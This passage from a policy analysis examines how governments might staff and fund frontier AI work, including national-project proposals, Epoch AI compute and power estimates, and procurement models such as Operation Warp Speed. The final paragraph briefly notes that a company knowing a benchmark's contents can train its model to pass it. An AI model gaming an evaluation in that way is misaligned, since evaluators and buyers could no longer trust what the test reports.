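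A joint appointment would let a researcher keep a company salary while working part of the week for the government, and a sabbatical would let them come for a year without giving up their career. Both create conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining because AISI tests Anthropic's models. The New York Times put the company's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported in May 2026 that it could soon reach $900 billion. At those prices, a stake worth $100,000 in early 2023 would have grown to as much as $22.5 million, before accounting for dilution from new shares. Few people with valuable stock would join if they had to sell it. But researchers who kept their stock would have a financial interest in how they judged a competitor's model, and those who returned to a company could take a state program's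 secrets with them. Joint appointments probably suit open scientific work better than evaluation or a classified program.

The Genesis Mission aims to train new people instead. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) announced a four-year doctoral program for about 100 students, who will each spend time at a company and at a national laboratory or similar facility. The department plans to spend up to $100 million, or about $250,000 per student per year, which presumably includes university costs. Only $20 million is for fiscal year 2027, and the rest depends on Congress.

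This is a sensible way to produce chemists and physicists who understand AI. It cannot staff a frontier program soon, because students who start in 2027 will finish in about 2031. The placement in industry will also introduce students to employers that pay far more than the laboratories do. The department has also asked for outside ideas on talent, and could use them to test Lockwood's proposals on a small scale.

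### If AI does more of the research

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read a parliamentary committee part of a letter in which AISI said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If AI keeps taking over research work, a government might not need to hire as many AI researchers, who are scarce.

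If AI doubled each researcher's output, 150 people could do the work of the team of 300. At $2 million each, that would save $300 million, or only 1.5% of the $20 billion budget. The larger benefit would be to a laboratory that can't fill its posts at any salary it is allowed to offer, because it could get by with a small group of good researchers, perhaps recruited from people who care about its mission.

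However, those few people might be harder to hire. Shanghai's Atria Dawn researchers used AI on nearly every task but still made most of the final decisions about methods. If AI writes the code and runs the tests, the ability to choose a promising experiment becomes more valuable, and companies will bid more for people who have it. Companies also have the best research models before anyone else, while a government usually has to wait for the released versions. AISI gets early access to several companies' models for testing, but a state laboratory that wanted to use such models to build a competitor would need a very different agreement.

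## Proposals for a single national AI project

A government that cannot hire frontier researchers one at a time could try to bring in whole companies. Since 2024 several Americans have proposed or predicted a single national AI project, usually on the model of the Manhattan Project. They argue mainly from security and national advantage, but they could also argue that such a project would be efficient, because it would pool chips and experiments that rival companies now pay for separately.

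### The proposals

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (quoted in Berg and Ho 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Epoch AI). The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies rather than a government laboratory. It also wanted AI orders to have the highest defense priority, so that suppliers would have to fill them first.

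In *The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that some form of government AI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture that works for the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. He also expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He says this is mainly a forecast, but he also argues that private companies could not protect such a technology from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should control it alone. He expects the government to be inefficient, acting late and clumsily as it did in the 1940s.

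The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, wants a public AI developer alongside the private ones. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) propose that the government build its own data centers, train models on them, organize public data and hire many AI experts. They would also regulate private AI companies somewhat like public utilities. They argue that public staff would cost less than contractors, that the government would not have to cover shareholders' profits, and that companies would charge less if they knew the government could do the work itself.

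In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo program as a model. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that a secret, centralized project would lose the public's trust and compete with China at building power plants and data centers, which China does very well. Their program would be civilian and open, and would fund technical approaches that companies neglect, as well as data, energy and wider use of AI.

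### What Washington did in 2026

None of these proposals seems to have become an official program by December 2026, and no bill for a single national laboratory seems to have advanced. The commission has turned to other matters. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on November 18, makes 30 recommendations. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), those on AI concern security reviews for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses and proof that exports of advanced chips to China won't displace American orders. On November 20, the chairmen of two House committees published a report on the same Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Its first group of recommendations, titled "Build the American Alternative", addresses a shortage of competitive American open-weight models rather than a lack of government laboratories.

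Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in stock to a new sovereign wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that President Trump was also interested in a public stake. A congressional report in August raised possible constitutional challenges to the bill, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The R Street Institute had already opposed government control of AI in June, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

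The Sanders bill would change who receives the profits without merging any research, but it could still affect efficiency indirectly. A fund that owned half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would lose money whenever the two outbid each other for chips, so it would have a reason to press them to cooperate and less reason to want them to compete.

The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing to a national project that exists, and it leaves the training of large models to companies.

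### Epoch AI's estimate

Berg and Ho asked how large a training run the United States could manage by the end of 2027 if it pooled private chips and spent as much as it did on its great projects of the past. They put the Manhattan Project's peak cost at 0.4% of national income, or $122 billion a year today, and Apollo's at 0.8%, or $244 billion. (Chessen and Martell give about 0.4% for both programs, perhaps because they use an average for Apollo.)

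The calculation starts with three years of spending at the Apollo rate. Hardware takes 80% of the money. An H100 performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic for each dollar of its cost, and this improves by 30% a year. The project could therefore buy

0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP a second.

Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed. At 40% utilization, a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would perform

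1.7 × 10²² × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

That is about 240 times the computation used for Grok 4. If the project spent the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project did, the figure would be half as large.

As a check, Berg and Ho projected how many AI chips the United States would have anyway if Nvidia's sales kept growing. They estimated the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But at 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, that many H100s would perform only 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, and reaching 3 × 10²⁹ in that time would require 65% utilization. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ is more reasonable.

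Berg and Ho estimate that the project's chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, so they conclude that power supply would not limit the project. The government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first, to get turbines and requisition electricity from nearby plants.

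The power estimate of 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10,200 watts, so 27 million H100s with cooling would need about 38 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, and Berg and Ho assume a gain of 40% a year, which would reduce the total to about 19 gigawatts after two years. They seem to have reached 7.4 by also multiplying by the 40% utilization. But a chip still draws considerable power while waiting for data, and chips in a training run usually draw much more than 40% of their maximum. The requirement could be up to 18 or 19 gigawatts, about twice the planned gas capacity. A project could split the run among several sites, though communication would be slower, or it could accept a smaller run.

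### The same money at lower efficiency

Every step of this estimate assumes that the project would perform as well as a good private laboratory. It would have to pay market prices, get its chips on time, achieve 40% utilization and complete a run hundreds of times larger than any on record without a long series of trials. Berg and Ho acknowledge that large runs need sequential preparatory experiments, and that this partly explains why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

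A public project might achieve less than Berg and Ho estimate, judging by the report's other cases. AuroraGPT's 20-billion-parameter model ran at 17–22% utilization, about half of what they assume, and its small models ran at 9–12%, about a quarter. The table recalculates their estimate at those levels of utilization. Berg and Ho judge that the full project would be about two years ahead of the normal trend, in which the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. They judge that pooling existing chips without extra spending would gain about one year. On that trend, each halving of efficiency would shorten the lead by six months.

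| Efficiency compared with a private laboratory | Run from Apollo-level spending | Run from 27 million H100s | Lead, full project | Lead, pooling only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 24 months | 12 months |
| Half | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 9.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 18 months | 6 months |
| A quarter | 3.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 12 months | none |

A national project that paid four times as much as a private laboratory for each useful operation could still train the largest model in the world if Congress gave it enough money. A government that cared only about being first might accept this inefficiency.

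The project's lead is more fragile than it looks in the table, which counts only computation. Training methods improve four- or fivefold a year. A project running at a quarter efficiency would lose its remaining advantage over an ordinary private laboratory if its methods were also a year out of date, perhaps because its researchers no longer talked to anyone outside.

A slow start would do as much damage. Aschenbrenner notes that Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Meanwhile, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant. A similar delay would use up the whole two-year lead.

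### How far companies have caught up

When Berg and Ho published their estimate in July 2025, $122 billion a year was far more than any AI laboratory spent. By late 2026 the gap had narrowed. Anthropic's computing bill was about $40 billion a year, and OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion. Together these come to nearly three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's share, though they include the cost of serving customers and much of the spending is rent. Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion, more than the $732 billion that three years at the Apollo rate would cost.

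Chips are still much less concentrated than money. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, about 4% of the 27 million in the estimate. Berg and Ho's price assumptions have held up well. They imply $34,000 per H100-equivalent, and Colossus 2 cost roughly $32,500.

At 40% utilization, Colossus 2 could perform about 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, 15 times the computation used to train Grok 4. No training run of that size is publicly known, though one may have happened, since companies keep their largest runs secret. But companies seem to prefer to use their chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. If companies that could do such a run choose not to, the size of the largest possible run is a doubtful measure of what a national project would gain.

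This weakens the case for new public money more than the case for pooling. Berg and Ho themselves found that private spending was on course to buy about as many chips as an Apollo-sized budget would. A project that took over those chips would mainly concentrate the country's hardware and add little to the total. Its advantage would then be the "pooling only" lead in the table, which disappears if the project is only a quarter as efficient as private labs.

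Taking the chips would also have a cost that the estimate omits, because they are already in use. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $40 billion a year in August 2026, and Anthropic's at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. If both companies had to stop serving customers for a 100-day run, they would lose about $30 billion and be slow to win some of those customers back.

### What pooling would save

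The best economic argument for a single project is that it would run each experiment only once. Final training runs used only 10–23% of research computing at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, and much of the rest may have gone to experiments that rivals also ran.

No outsider knows how much the laboratories' work overlaps, but a hypothetical example shows how much a merger could save. Suppose five laboratories each spend $10 billion a year on research computing, $1.5 billion of it on final runs and $8.5 billion on other work. If half of that other work is the same at all five, a merged laboratory could do the repeated part once and save $17 billion a year. It would also need only one set of final runs, which would save another $6 billion. The same research would then cost $27 billion a year instead of $50 billion.

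The merged laboratory would cost the same as the five companies it replaced if it were 54% as efficient. At half their efficiency it would cost $54 billion, slightly more than the five combined. The break-even efficiency would rise to 71% if only a quarter of the other work overlapped, and fall to 37% if three-quarters did. Anyone arguing for a merger on grounds of cost would therefore need evidence about overlap that only the companies have. METR's staff inside Anthropic, or government evaluators with similar access to several laboratories, might be able to estimate the overlap.

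A single buyer could also end the bidding war for chips and researchers. Nvidia would find it harder to raise prices with only one American customer, and no rival could offer a researcher $100 million to leave. But Nvidia sells abroad, and researchers can move to London or start companies in other fields. Berg and Ho warn that a crash program might well push chip prices up.

Merging the laboratories would probably help most by letting them share secrets. A method that works at one laboratory now reaches the others slowly, but in a merged project it could reach everyone in a day. Aschenbrenner also thinks that a single project could pause to deal with a safety problem, whereas a company would fear being overtaken if it did.

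Even if merging the five laboratories cut the cost of research by almost half, the savings would not go to the Treasury. Investors and customers now pay for the laboratories' research, including any duplicated work, and the government pays only for what it uses. A merger could shift the remaining cost to taxpayers.

### What pooling would risk

When a country has a single AI project, one mistake can set back its whole effort. The Swiss team seems to have set the learning rate too low for its large Apertus model, which made the model worse, but good models were still available from Alibaba and Meta, which had made different choices. If five independent approaches each have a 30% chance of producing an important advance in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A single project could match that only if it were very good at choosing which approach to pursue.

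The managers of a single national project could fund several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project did this, with several methods of enriching uranium, a separate route through plutonium, and two bomb designs, but it had a wartime budget and an unusually powerful director. In peacetime, a manager who keeps paying for a team that seems to be losing has to explain the duplication to auditors, while a rival company can pursue a different approach without anyone's permission. Chessen and Martell propose that the government fund the approaches that companies ignore, which would add variety where a merger would reduce it.

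Politics would affect where the project was located and who got its contracts. When Congress ordered a new heavy rocket in 2010, it told NASA to reuse the Space Shuttle's contracts and workforce as far as practicable, which protected jobs in particular states. Congress would be tempted to do the same with a national AI project, but spreading the chips over many districts would slow communication between them. Concentrating the chips would work better technically but be harder to defend in public. Berg and Ho note that the Manhattan Project forced homeowners to leave.

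#### Security rules and foreign researchers

Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed facilities and less freedom to quit. These measures might stop a spy from copying a model that cost $100 billion to train. They would also leave fewer people to hire, since clearance rules would exclude many foreign researchers and some citizens would refuse the conditions.

The formula that Tadepalli took from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress depends on labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45, gives a rough price. If the rules cost a project 40% of its research labor, progress would slow to 0.6^0.55, or 76% of its former speed. To make up for this with chips alone, the project would need

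(1 ÷ 0.6)^(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 1.87

times as much research computing. On a $20 billion budget that is more than $17 billion a year, far more than it would cost to pay 300 researchers private salaries. AI that does much of the work would reduce the loss, because the formula counts AI as labor. But the formula also treats researchers as interchangeable, and a project that lost the few people who choose good experiments could suffer much more.

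The need for the rules is disputed. Aschenbrenner claims that private laboratories' security is so poor that they might as well hand their work to the Chinese government. Lockwood (2024) replies in *A critique of the call for public AI* that sites training frontier models are at least as secure as classified data centers, because the companies fear the same spies. Both had worked in the industry, but neither gives evidence that an outsider could check. If Lockwood is right, the strictest rules would be very burdensome while adding little protection.

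#### Budgets

Congress might also let the project's funding lapse. The federal shutdown of autumn 2025 lasted 43 days. Hardware for Berg and Ho's project would cost about $586 billion, and if it lost its value evenly over four years, as they assume, each idle day would waste $400 million. A 43-day stop would waste $17 billion, nearly twice what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. Lockwood, a government contractor during one such lapse, was paid only because the employer covered salaries until Congress acted.

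This risk is easier to remove than the others. Contractor-run laboratories can usually keep operating for a while on money left over from earlier years. The multiyear contracts the commission requested would protect a project from annual funding disputes, although a new president could still cancel the project.

### The Vanderbilt report and Lockwood's reply

Lockwood wrote the critique in October 2024 as a set of annotations to Sitaraman and Pascal's report, published a few weeks earlier. Lockwood had worked at NERSC, the Department of Energy's computing center at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, before moving to Microsoft, and so knew both government and industry unusually well. Lockwood may also be biased, since Microsoft sells computing to the government and has invested billions in OpenAI, although Lockwood says the views are personal. Sitaraman is a law professor, and Pascal spent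 over a decade in government, including seven years at the White House.

The sharpest disagreement is about staff. Sitaraman and Pascal expect mission-driven public employees to cost less than contractors and to make the government a better judge of what it buys. Lockwood calls this absurd for AI, because the government offers neither competitive pay nor a culture that supports its best people. The UK's AI Security Institute has since provided partial support for Sitaraman and Pascal's view. Its staff evaluate companies' models very well for a fraction of private-sector pay, but it has not tried to train a frontier model, which a full public program would have to do.

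Sitaraman and Pascal point to late and overpriced defense projects and argue that the government would work faster in-house than through contractors. Lockwood replies that defense is the wrong comparison. The Department of Energy already runs large computing programs through contractors, and Lockwood argues that its machines are late because nobody has built anything like them before. Aurora supports this reply, since it was late because Intel's GPU was late, and a government engineer in Intel's place would have faced the same manufacturing problems. Lux, which used a chip already on sale, took 13 months.

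The saving on profits also looks small. Anthropic made an overall operating loss across the first three quarters of 2026, so there was no profit to save. Nvidia and other suppliers earn larger margins, but a public laboratory would pay those too unless it made its own chips. Sitaraman and Pascal include hardware in their description of the AI supply chain but do not estimate the cost of a public version.

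Their argument about dependence is stronger. A company that is the only supplier of an essential service can raise its price or refuse to serve. They cite Elon Musk's decision to withhold Starlink, a satellite internet service, from a Ukrainian attack. Lockwood asks when a major technology company has ever withheld a product from the American government over politics. His only reply to the Starlink example is that Musk isn't an agent of the government, which largely concedes that a private supplier can refuse service. Still, a government can reduce its dependence more cheaply than by building everything itself. It can buy from several companies and keep an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

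Lockwood doubted that a public machine could finish training a very large model, and issued a challenge to train one with a trillion parameters on any of the ten fastest government computers. The Swiss have partly met that challenge with Apertus, trained on the public supercomputer Alps. Apertus has only 70 billion parameters, but it uses all of them for every token, and training it took about two-thirds as much computation as training DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro. Public machines can evidently handle training runs of this size, and Apertus's weakness had other causes.

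Sitaraman and Pascal answer doubts about the government's ability by listing its successes, including the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the internet. Lockwood replies that the government innovates when nobody can make money from something, as with going to the Moon, and that AI is profitable. The argument is strong, though Lockwood weakens it by saying elsewhere in the same notes that the AI industry has no clear path to profit. Two years of revenue growth have mostly settled that question in the argument's favor. Companies now have strong reasons to build general-purpose models, and a government that built one too would compete with them for the same chips and people. Sitaraman and Pascal's case is stronger for uses with few paying customers, such as safety research or tools for administering veterans' benefits.

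### Buying a rocket and paying for knowledge

Two well-known studies of public research spending seem to conflict. One makes the government look extremely wasteful, while the other makes its research look like one of the best investments in the economy.

In 2011 NASA used its standard cost model to estimate what it would have paid to develop SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. The estimate was about $4 billion under its traditional contracts, which reimburse a company's costs and add a fee, and about $1.7 billion with a more commercial approach. NASA verified that SpaceX had actually spent about $300 million, plus $90 million on the smaller Falcon 1, from which it reused some technology. The estimate for traditional contracting was about ten times that total.

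The ratio is rough because it compares a real cost with a model's prediction. SpaceX was also an exceptional company, and even the commercial version of the model overestimated SpaceX's costs more than fourfold. Still, the direction of the difference is plausible, because a contractor that gets its costs back has little reason to cut them. NASA instead paid SpaceX fixed amounts for reaching agreed milestones, and SpaceX also put its own money into the rocket, which it could sell to other customers.

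In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined research budgets at five large federal agencies since the Second World War. They identified changes that Congress had made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy, then tracked American business productivity afterward. Increases in nondefense research raised productivity, but only after most of a decade or more. The implied return was 150–300%, and they attributed about a quarter of business productivity growth since the war to government-funded research. They found no similar effect for defense research.

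These results are compatible because NASA was buying a product it could describe in advance. A rocket either carries a given load to orbit or it doesn't, so the buyer can set a fixed price and leave the method to the seller. Fieldhouse and Mertens, by contrast, measured knowledge that spread to people who had not paid for it. A company would have underinvested in that research because competitors would have shared the benefit, and no one could have written a contract for the results beforehand.

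For AI, the rocket comparison supports buying chips, data centers and models of a known standard from companies at fixed prices. The research finding supports public funding for work that others can read and use, such as Argonne's software for cleaning up scientific papers or the K2 Team's published training records. A government that funds such work should not expect it to improve its own model's capability per dollar much, since rivals benefit too. The returns will also arrive too late for a race that companies measure in months.

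A secret national project would lose the advantages of fixed-price contracts and shared knowledge. Its managers could not specify a new kind of intelligence well enough to set a fixed price, so they would probably have to reimburse costs, and secrecy would keep the knowledge from spreading. The project would resemble defense research, for which Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear gain in productivity. It could still be worth having for military reasons, as the atomic bomb was to its sponsors, but neither study suggests it would save money. The evidence on research gives much more support to Chessen and Martell's open program.

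Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid-19 vaccines, is another model for organizing an urgent effort. Starting in May 2020, the government backed six vaccines from different companies, using three kinds of technology. It paid several of the companies to develop and test their vaccines, and had factories produce doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Pfizer declined development money but accepted a $1.95 billion advance order that depended on its vaccine being authorized. Regulators authorized two of the six vaccines by the end of the year. Some of the others came late or never reached American patients, and the government treated their cost as insurance in case other vaccines failed.

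Under an AI version, the government could promise to buy a certain amount of service from any company whose model passed a secret government test by a given date. It could also pay several laboratories to bring their security up to a military standard. Unlike a merger, this would keep several laboratories working in parallel, which protects against a single bad choice. The test would be the hard part. A manufacturer cannot easily fake the infection counts in a vaccine trial, but a company that knows roughly what an AI benchmark contains can train its model for it. The government would need evaluators good enough to keep changing the questions, though building that team would be a much smaller task than building a frontier laboratory.
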